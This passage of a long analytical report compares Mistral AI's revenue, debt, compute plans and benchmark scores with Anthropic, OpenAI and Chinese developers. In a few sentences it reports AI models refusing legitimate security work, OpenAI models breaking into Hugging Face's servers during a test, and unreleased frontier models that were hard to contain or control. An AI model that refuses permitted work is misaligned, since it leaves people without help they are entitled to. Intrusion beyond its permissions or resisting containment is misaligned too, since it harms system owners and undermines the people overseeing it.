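The best reason to think that Mistral could still catch up is Anthropic's history. At the start of 2025 Anthropic had a run rate of about $1 billion, which Mistral hopes to reach two years later, at the end of 2026. AllMind calculates that Anthropic then grew about 47-fold in roughly sixteen months. OpenAI was about six times Anthropic's size at the start of 2025, but Anthropic passed it within eighteen months.

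Anthropic's customers can multiply their metered use without a new contract or a visit from an engineer, while Mistral's installation work usually requires one or the other. For Mistral's roughly 125 enterprise customers to supply $50 billion a year, each would have to pay an average of $400 million, whereas only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend $10 million or more. Mistral would need a product that many more customers buy or that customers use far more heavily, and it would have to win new customers from companies already selling to them. It also started much further behind, at a fiftieth of OpenAI's size, whereas Anthropic started at a sixth.

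### Revenue from Europe

Mistral is unlikely to be Europe's main supplier, given what is public about where Anthropic's revenue comes from. In principle, it could lead in Europe without matching the American companies' worldwide sales.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief Chinese report on the company's listing documents. The report gives no separate figure for Europe. Anthropic booked about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its fourth-quarter revenue must have been between $1.4 billion, the third-quarter figure, and $2.25 billion, the amount a full quarter at its year-end pace would have produced. Revenue for the year was therefore $3.9 billion to $4.8 billion, of which $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion came from abroad. That foreign revenue alone exceeds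 the €1 billion that Mistral forecast for its total 2026 revenue.

If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from outside the United States in 2026, that amounted to about $11 billion between January and September. Europe would need to account for only about a tenth of the $11 billion to exceed Mistral's full-year target, and a lower share would be surprising given how many of the world's large companies are European. OpenAI is private and does not have to disclose sales by region, but Europe would need to supply only just over 5% of its revenue for the nine months to exceed the same target. European customers therefore very probably spend more with each of the two American companies than with Mistral, even if all of Mistral's revenue is counted as European, although it also has government customers in Singapore and Morocco.

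A company that downloads Mistral Small 4 and runs it on its own servers pays Mistral nothing, while nearly all business use of Claude produces a bill. Revenue therefore understates how much Europeans use Mistral's models, and the accounts don't show by how much. Revenue is a better measure of which developers European customers are paying to build the next models. Some of these customers buy Claude through a second American company, such as Amazon or Google, and so have two American suppliers for a single model. Such partners brought in about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025.

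## How revenue becomes computing capacity

In May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a French National Assembly committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence on other countries. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or about $10 billion a year. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a French nuclear reactor. A developer can take in about $20 billion a year by selling the tokens a gigawatt produces, which leaves about half of the revenue after direct costs.

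These are round figures, and Mensch was asking for more public contracts at the time, but they allow a rough estimate of how much growth Mistral could fund from sales alone. At $50 million a megawatt, a company with $1 billion of annual sales and a 50% margin could pay for 10 new megawatts a year if it spent the whole margin on data centres. Those would add $200 million, or 20%, to its annual sales. But Mensch told the same hearing that Mistral was putting 1 billion into research and development in 2026, about twice that margin.

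Companies have to pay for buildings and chips before they can sell anything made with them. A developer that wants to grow quickly therefore needs money from investors or lenders, and its revenue helps persuade them that customers will pay for the new capacity.

### Mistral's plans and the money behind them

Mistral's plans have grown since January, when Mensch expected to invest about €1 billion in 2026. The company is putting €4 billion into data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision. One site is running outside Paris, and a €1.2 billion site is under construction in Sweden. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030.

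At Mensch's price, 200 megawatts would cost $10 billion over five years, more than twice the €4 billion. A gigawatt would cost $10 billion a year, ten times the annual sales Mistral hopes to reach this December. To use all of it for paying customers, Mistral would need $20 billion in annual sales by 2030, on his figures. Sales would have to slightly more than double every year for four years, which is fast but slower than the growth Mistral is aiming for in 2026. Mistral AI (2026) now describes the goal as "up to 1 GW", which is closer to an upper limit than a commitment.

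Mistral has borrowed part of the money, raising $830 million of debt in March 2026, as VentureBeat reported. According to NeuronFeed, an AI news site, the money came from seven banks and pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Lenders want to know whether a company can pay interest even in a bad year. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on the loan would be about $66 million a year. That was manageable for a company with the $400 million run rate Mensch had announced a month earlier. A year before, when Mistral's run rate was between $20 million and $60 million, the interest would have exceeded its sales.

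Shareholders have provided more. In September 2025 Mistral sold €1.7 billion of new shares at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML. A year later it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Mistral called this the largest share sale ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led it, alongside the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also bought shares.

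The €3 billion Mistral raised (about $3.5 billion) would pay for 70 megawatts over five years at Mensch's price, about a third of the 2027 goal. Some of it will go to research and expansion abroad instead. In *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, Mealha quotes Mensch as saying that the long-term plan is "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". He added that the compute Mistral owns would "grow around 100% in the next five years". Taken literally, that means it would only double, which contradicts the gigawatt goal. He probably meant that Mistral would own nearly all the compute it uses.

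### European Compute Units

Mensch's main complaint to the National Assembly was that European companies do not yet realise how much AI they will use, so American developers are better placed to invest before customers arrive. France has an average electricity surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and he expected most of it to go to whichever companies could commit money first. Mistral wanted more customers willing to sign five- or seven-year contracts.

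In August Mistral announced that it is assembling a group of large organisations that each commit to buying computing capacity over several years. The commitments become European Compute Units, which give holders access to data centres that Mistral builds. Customers can spend the units on any product in Mistral's cloud and do not have to choose in advance.

Suppose 20 companies each promised €20 million a year for five years (invented numbers). None of them could justify a data centre alone, but together they would have promised €2 billion, or about $2.3 billion. At Mensch's price, that would pay for roughly 46 megawatts. Mistral could borrow from a bank against these contracts, start building, and repay the loan as the customers paid. The customers would be assured of capacity during a shortage, but they would risk paying for more than they needed or being tied to Mistral after a competitor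 became cheaper.

Mistral AI published endorsements from the heads of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investment institution. ASML, CMA CGM and the Caisse des Dépôts were already Mistral's customers. None of the four executives gives a sum, and Mistral has not published the price of a unit or the total pledged. It is therefore too early to tell whether the scheme has brought in new demand or mainly lengthened existing relationships.

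### Microsoft as a customer

The largest known promise comes from Microsoft, an American company. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity under "a multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft". Microsoft will use this capacity to develop AI and deliver its own cloud and AI services. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, called Vera Rubin. In a separate part of the agreement, Microsoft offers its customers two of Mistral's models. These customers can also run Mistral's models on their own hardware without an outside connection.

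Microsoft is paying as a customer. Its president, Brad Smith, said the deal included no new stake in Mistral, according to Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Some of the coverage still described the deal as an investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll" much of Mistral's expansion. Microsoft already held shares in Mistral, and Stanciuc suggests that it avoided buying more because EU competition authorities had previously looked into the relationship.

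The agreement still helps Mistral raise money elsewhere. The company told AFP that the agreement "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing" of its computing business. A bank that lends against a lease to Microsoft relies largely on Microsoft's ability to pay, which is far easier to judge than a three-year-old start-up's.

Neither company has disclosed the contract's value, its length or the amount of capacity. "Multibillion" implies at least about $2 billion. Spread over five years, that would equal 40% of Mistral's year-end target each year, or 20% if spread over ten. Mistral could therefore come to depend on one buyer as heavily as Anthropic depends on its five largest customers.

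That would give Microsoft considerable influence when the contract came up for renewal. Mistral will have debts to repay on machines that lose value quickly, while Microsoft has its own data centres and leases others. Mistral's researchers and other customers also cannot use the machines that Microsoft rents during the lease. Nothing in the joint announcement reserves those machines for Mistral's models, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and Claude through its cloud, so a Mistral data centre could end up running inference for Mistral's competitors.

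In May Mensch told the National Assembly that Europe should think about independence in terms of leverage, and that it gains leverage over the United States by selling it digital services. At the time, about 75% of Mistral's revenue came from Europe. Microsoft's lease is such a sale, and Microsoft does need more capacity in Europe. But Microsoft has much better alternatives than Mistral does, so the American side probably has most of the leverage. The deal makes more sense as a way for Mistral to build capacity sooner than its European sales would allow.

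### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic makes the same kind of commitments as Mistral's customers, on a much larger scale. Its November filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic has not yet spent this money, and Rijo says the contracts cover about two decades. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments that the $895.4 billion total does not include.

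Leases with Google and Broadcom, which helped design Google's AI chips, account for nearly a third of the commitments. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the agreements with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. In the week between the first and second versions of the filing, the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose by $6.8 billion, almost twice what Mistral raised in September.

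The commitments equal about thirteen years of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter pace. The $70 billion due in the next year is slightly more than a year's sales at that pace, but less than the October run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, enough to cover two years of payments at that level. After that, it will need continued growth or new investors.

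Suppliers accept this risk partly because they share in the gains. Anthropic said one of its funding rounds included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested in that round, and Samsung has invested in Mistral too. A supplier that invests in a developer can get some of its money back as orders, so its investment is weaker evidence of the developer's worth than a pension fund's would be.

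Some of the contracts rely on other companies' credit. In one arrangement, a separate company borrows money, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, then uses the lease payments to service the debt. capefearadvisors puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lenders therefore rely mainly on Broadcom's credit, much as a bank financing Mistral's data centre could rely on Microsoft's. Forkast puts the total for such debt at $71 billion, but this appears to include a $36 billion follow-on financing that was still preliminary.

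Anthropic has leased a Kentucky campus of about 401 megawatts from the data-centre operator TeraWulf for twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. That one lease covers twice the capacity Mistral hopes to have in all its data centres by 2027.

### Profits and losses

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments and financing. The company attributes the swing mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

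The short-term compute is more relevant to the comparison with Mistral. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher, so it has to predict demand more than a year ahead. In 2026 its prediction was too low, and it paid a premium to cover the shortfall. It could afford this because the extra capacity served paying customers. A developer with less revenue would have had to turn customers away or limit their use. Predicting too much demand would be more dangerous, since Anthropic would owe rent on unused machines.

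Anthropic's net loss, which includes every gain and cost, was far larger, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104 billion over nine months. An accounting adjustment related to its financing made up $94 billion of the nine-month loss. Anthropic had raised some of its money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares its lenders can claim are worth more, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

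Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the investor's claim becomes worth $9 billion and the company records a loss of $8 billion, though it has not paid anyone that money. The other shareholders bear the loss because they own a smaller part of the company once the lender converts. This is why Anthropic could report an enormous net loss while it was close to breaking even on its operations. The remaining $10 billion of the nine-month loss is well above its operating loss of about $1.3 billion, so other non-operating costs must have contributed.

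OpenAI's losses come from its operations. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it, the operating loss was $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue. These numbers are less precise than Anthropic's, as the $10.9 billion was calculated from reported profit margins, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Revenue grew faster than the loss, so OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of sales. But OpenAI still relies on investors to fund more than half of its spending.

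Mistral does not appear to have published a profit or loss. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the company has indicated it is not profitable because of its compute costs, but the site gives little support for this and uses an old revenue figure. Mensch gave better evidence in his testimony, where he put research and development at 1 billion for the year, probably in euros. If Mistral books $655 million to $700 million in 2026, that spending would exceed its revenue by about $460 million to $505 million, before counting sales staff, installation work or inference. Even the full €1 billion in revenue would only cover research and development.

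Mensch may have been counting the same billion he had set aside for chips in January. In that case Mistral would spread much of the cost over several years in its accounts, and its 2026 loss would be smaller. A profit still seems very unlikely. Mistral's position is therefore closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, though the sums are far smaller.

### What investors pay for a dollar of sales

Mistral's September valuation of €21 billion (about $24.4 billion) is 24 times the $1 billion of ARR it is aiming for in December. Anthropic ended its first day of trading, 19 November, valued at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so on these figures investors paid almost the same for a dollar of sales at either company.

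The comparison depends heavily on which sales figure is used. For OpenAI, the table uses the valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion that Blake reported.

| Company and date of valuation | Valuation | Annual sales | Valuation ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, September 2025 | $13.6 billion | $0.35 billion (ARR then reported) | 39 |
| Mistral, September 2026 | $24.4 billion | $1 billion (December target) | 24 |
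| Mistral, September 2026 | $24.4 billion | $0.4 billion (last published run rate) | 61 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,750 billion | $67.8 billion (third quarter × 4) | 26 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,750 billion | $81 billion (October run rate) | 22 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1,400 billion | $50 billion (run rate) | 28 |

The multiples of 24 and 26 are close partly by coincidence, because the comparison is between Mistral's future sales and Anthropic's past ones. If Mistral was on track in September, its run rate was about $750 million to $810 million, and investors valued it at 30 to 33 times that. Mistral also negotiated its valuation with a few investors, some of whom, such as ASML, Luxembourg and a fund with EU backing, may care about more than profit. Anthropic's valuation, by contrast, is a market price on one day. By 4 December its shares had risen enough to bring its multiple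 to about 32.

Two companies, or three, cannot establish a rule. They do suggest that investors are not marking Mistral down for being European or small, and may even be paying extra for its sales. Mistral raises less money mainly because it sells less:

money raised = share of the company sold × valuation multiple × annual sales

Mistral raised $3.5 billion in September by selling about 14% of the company at a valuation of 24 times its $1 billion revenue target. Anthropic's share sale brought in about $81 billion for less than 5% of the company at the first-day price. By selling the same proportion, Mistral would have raised about $1.1 billion, enough to pay for about 23 megawatts over five years at Mensch's price. The amount Anthropic raised is more than three times Mistral's entire September valuation.

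## Whether Europe has a developer at the frontier

No European-owned company had a model at the frontier in early December 2026. Mistral came closest, but its newest model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26 on an index where Anthropic's best public model scored 65. Mistral's small revenue explains only part of this gap, because several Chinese developers that are also far smaller than Anthropic have built better models than Mistral.

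### Three tests of frontier status

The frontier has no official boundary, so the simplest test is a model's score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. The version launched on 27 October gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the score now comes from tests with private questions or answers, so developers cannot easily train their models on them.

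Another test is how many months a developer is behind the leader, counted from when the leader first released a model as good as the developer's best one today. Suppose that in January Anthropic released a model that scored 26, and in October Mistral matched it (the dates are invented). Mistral would then be nine months behind, however much Anthropic had improved since January. A customer satisfied with January's best model might not mind the delay.

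The last test is which models customers use for their hardest paid work, such as long programming jobs where mistakes are expensive. Customers' choices depend on factors that a benchmark average can hide, such as price and whether a model refuses the task.

All three tests compare public models, which makes the developers that are behind look closer to the frontier than they are. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 about three weeks after its first preview, so the gap between its private and public models is probably much smaller.

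### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released its weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many small parts, and it sends each token through only a few of them, using 49 billion parameters. This makes a very large model cheaper to run. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral gives the number as 3,800.

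*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) ranks the released version of Large 4 tenth of 23 models, with a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported a score of 38 for the preview. The score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, which lowered scores generally, not because the model got worse. On both versions of the index, Large 4 was behind the best Chinese open models and ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China.

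Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Mistral's best model also scores below much cheaper Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36 in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 even at its lowest effort setting, which uses the least computation per answer. Mistral is therefore well short of the frontier by the benchmark test, wherever the cutoff is set.

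Mistral's lag in months is harder to measure because scores from before October use a different scale from later ones. A developer's small models often match its flagship from a generation or so earlier. If that holds for Haiku 5.5, Mistral is at least one generation behind Anthropic.

Mistral's case for Large 4 depends mainly on coding and computer security. Mistral reports 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, one point more than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, treats the two as tied and puts Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 60.9%. The two also tied on a broader coding index, where Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. Professional users might value that efficiency more than a point or two of accuracy.

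Mistral also says Large 4 leads open models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, but this claim looks weaker. Large 4 scored 19.7% and a DeepSeek model 19.3%. Two days before Mistral's announcement, Artificial Analysis had published scores of 28% for an updated version of that DeepSeek model and 46% for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis used its own test set-up, so its scores are not strictly comparable with Mistral's, but Mistral's lead is only 0.4 points, and modest variation in the results could erase it.

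Mistral also commissioned the data company Surge to have graders compare code from pairs of models without knowing which model had written it. The graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 64% of cases each, and to DeepSeek's model in 56%. They preferred it to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in only 22%. Mistral published this result itself and had no reason to exaggerate the loss, so it is good evidence of how far Mistral trails Anthropic.

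### The hardest paid work

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. The main alternative Mowshowitz considers for such work is OpenAI's Astra, and he finds Fable little better than Opus 5.5 for everyday use. This is one writer's judgement, but prices are consistent with it. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, even after the 20% cut that *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes. Maier lists Mistral's Large 4 at $0.70 and $2.10. Customers who pay 11 times as much for input and 19 times as much for output must expect Fable to do something that Large 4 cannot.

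Security work is a partial exception. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The result reflects the companies' safety rules as well as the models' skill. Refusals also affected the response to a real attack in July, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to a less capable open model that would do it, from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM.

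Large 4 could have filled that role, but it would have had competition. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for security. In Mistral's own chart of a wider security index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind models from Xiaomi (56%) and DeepSeek (57%). Booz Allen, a US government contractor, reported that Large 4 found flaws in source code about as often as other leading security models did, at an attractive cost. This endorsement appeared in Mistral's announcement and is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it suggests that Large 4 is good enough for some demanding work.

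Mistral may not need the best general-purpose models to have a business. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described the company as clearly behind, but argued that companies will eventually expect the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software. This is a plausible argument for Mistral's sales, but it does not make Mistral a frontier developer.

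### Mensch's claim that Mistral would catch up

On 8 October, two days after the preview, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American companies. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that, as evidence, he called Large 4 a technological leap and said Mistral had trained it with much more compute, which allowed it to work on tasks for hours. He also expected Mistral's models to become much better at mathematics in the coming months.

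A developer that reaches every level of performance eight months after Anthropic stays eight months behind, so Mistral has to improve faster than Anthropic to catch up. Mistral's use of more compute than before is evidence that its models are improving, but not that they are improving faster than Anthropic's.

The best support for Mensch came three weeks later, when Mistral had raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28.3% to 41% by continuing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives feedback on the results. Another five weeks at that pace would have brought its score level with Mythos 5.1's. Mistral said it saw "no signs of saturation" in these gains, but Maier points out that its promise of further rapid improvement is a forecast. A new model often improves quickly when its developer starts training it for a kind of task, then improves more slowly.

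The American companies also kept improving. The highest score on the Intelligence Index was 58 on 27 October, for Opus 5.5, and rose to 65 when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That widened Mistral's gap to the leader from 32 points to 39. To reach 65 by early April, six months after Mensch spoke, Mistral would have to gain almost ten points a month from December, and it would match the top score only if nobody else had released a better model by then.

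The few months Mensch allowed have not passed, so the claim could still come true, but it looks very unlikely. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), written when the preview appeared, judged that Large 4 could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and nothing published since has changed that. It would be much easier to defend the narrower claim that Mistral could soon match the best open models from China. Large 4 is six points behind DeepSeek's and Z.ai's released models and already ties with them on some coding tests.

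### Developers with little revenue and better models

Mistral's revenue is about an eightieth of Anthropic's, but low revenue does not necessarily mean weak models. If revenue determined quality, other developers with low sales should also have weak models. The table lists each developer's best score on the October version of the index, or on its minor November update, beside its main sources of money.

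| Developer | Best score | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 65 | AI sales of $81 billion a year, investors |
| OpenAI (US) | 57 (October) | AI sales of $50 billion a year, investors |
| Google (US) | 50 | Advertising and cloud services |
| Moonshot (China) | 46 | Investors |
| Meta (US) | 44 | Advertising |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | Founded with a hedge fund's money |
| Z.ai (China) | 32 | Share sales |
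| Mistral (France) | 26 | Investors and lenders, AI sales of perhaps $1 billion a year |

The Chinese developers are the strongest evidence against the inference. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing gives revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024, about $43 million. Its sales have certainly changed since then, but they would have to be 23 times the 2024 figure to reach Mistral's December target. Comparable figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek do not appear to be public. Z.ai and DeepSeek nevertheless have better open models than Mistral, which hosts a Chinese model for customers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased in October, was only four points behind Google's best model. It also scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than any American model Artificial Analysis had tested.

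The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one, which has more private tests. The gap may have grown because the new tasks are harder and spread the scores out, or because developers of open models train them more heavily for well-known public tests. Either way, Chinese models look weaker on the new version, which is probably more reliable, but still better than Mistral's.

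American officials offer distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as another explanation for the Chinese results. A developer that trains its own model on an American model's answers to a million programming problems gets many of the benefits of the other company's research for the price of the tokens. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

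How much distillation helped is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American revenue has indirectly paid for some of the Chinese models' quality, and Z.ai and Moonshot are weaker evidence that a developer can do well without much money. But a company with little revenue can still get good models through distillation, at least until the American companies find a way to stop it. Distillation cannot easily explain how Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench, since a model trained only to copy others would not normally beat them.

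Mistral says it trained Large 4 "from scratch" and that the model has a clear lineage. Training from scratch means Mistral did not start from another developer's weights. The phrase alone does not show whether any of the training text came from other models.

### Google, Meta and the early Anthropic

Google and Meta show that a developer can fund models without selling them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and Meta had about $200 billion, both mostly from advertising. Either could fund a laboratory much larger than Mistral from existing profits, so their revenue from AI predicts little about what they can build.

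Google and Meta have not taken the lead despite their money. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 in October, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to the same testing firm's November article, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. Meta has a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, which leads one of the nine tests in the index. Still, Meta, with $200 billion of annual revenue, was roughly level with Moonshot, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023.

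Anthropic at the start of 2025 is a closer parallel to Mistral. Its sales were then at the level Mistral is aiming for now, and its Claude models were already among the best at programming. Less than two years ago, a company with sales on that scale could therefore have frontier models. But Anthropic could spend far more than it earned, since Amazon alone had by then promised to invest $8 billion in it. Competing has also become more expensive since then.

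Revenue and model quality also affect each other, as the success of Claude Code and the poor reception of GPT-6.2 suggest. Mistral's low revenue is probably both a result and a cause of its weaker models. The close match between revenue and rank at the top of the table is therefore less informative than it looks.

Judging by these cases, a developer's AI revenue is a poor guide to how good its models are at a given moment. The total money it has, whether from customers, investors or an advertising business, is a better guide, but Meta's score shows that money does not guarantee good models. Revenue matters more later, because a developer that earns enough from customers can continue if investors stop funding it.

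### How much compute a frontier model needs

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason not to equate money with quality. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the recent growth in models' capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same amount of calculation. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

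Mistral's training run can be compared with that number. The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Training Large 4 took 3,800 chips 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips can each do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Assuming Mistral achieved 35% of that, training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or a sixth of Kaplan's limit. With faster 8-bit arithmetic, it might have been a third. These are rough estimates, but even a tenfold difference from Anthropic's total, in either direction, would be much smaller than the difference in sales.

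The run was also cheap by the industry's standards. Stock told Nolan that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster. At Mensch's price of $10 billion a year for a gigawatt, two months on that cluster cost about $17 million, less than 2% of the sales Mistral hopes to be making by December. Mistral could have afforded a run several times as large, so its revenue did not directly prevent it from using as much training compute as many Claude models did.

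A developer's final training run is only a small part of its work, however. Researchers find better methods by training many experimental models and discarding most of them. Each experiment uses chips, so Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic can test many more ideas at once than Mistral can, and keep the successful ones secret. This is probably the main way the revenue gap leads to a gap in quality. Kaplan is an executive at Anthropic, which has the leading model, so he has an interest in crediting its research over its spending. But his figures also favor Mistral, because they imply that a small developer with a very good idea could still compete.

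### Other European developers

Most of Europe's other well-known AI companies build models for one kind of task, so they do not compete with Mistral. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators. DeepL, in Cologne, specialises in translation. ElevenLabs, which two Polish founders started in London, specialises in synthetic speech. Synthesia, in London, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Helsing, in Munich, develops military AI. Some of these companies are among the best in the world in their fields, but none sells a general-purpose model that a customer could use in place of Claude or Large 4.

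Other European companies have stopped competing at the frontier or build on existing models. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's candidate for a general-purpose developer, but in 2024 it shifted to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Lovable, in Stockholm, sells a tool that builds applications from written instructions and relies on other companies' models. Multiverse Computing, in San Sebastián, compresses existing models so that they run on cheaper machines.

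Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a general-purpose model called Apertus in 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published its training data as well as its weights. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as Large 4, and the universities designed it more for transparency than for matching the leading companies. AMI Labs, which the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun founded in Paris, is more ambitious. It is developing "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings change, because LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a European company could reach the frontier in world models without first catching up in language models, but AMI has no product comparable to Claude.

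The strongest AI laboratory headquartered in Europe is Google DeepMind in London, which develops Gemini with colleagues in California. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 50 is nearly twice Mistral's. Europe therefore has researchers who can build models close to the frontier, including some who, like Mensch, have left DeepMind. But Google has owned the laboratory since 2014, and Alphabet's management in California decides how much compute it gets and who may use its models.

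## What technological independence means and how much of it Mistral offers

How much independence Mistral offers depends on how a customer gets its models and on what the customer means by independence. A company that has downloaded Mistral Small 4 and runs it on its own servers can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides, but one that uses a Mistral model through Google's cloud has no such assurance, even though Mistral is French.

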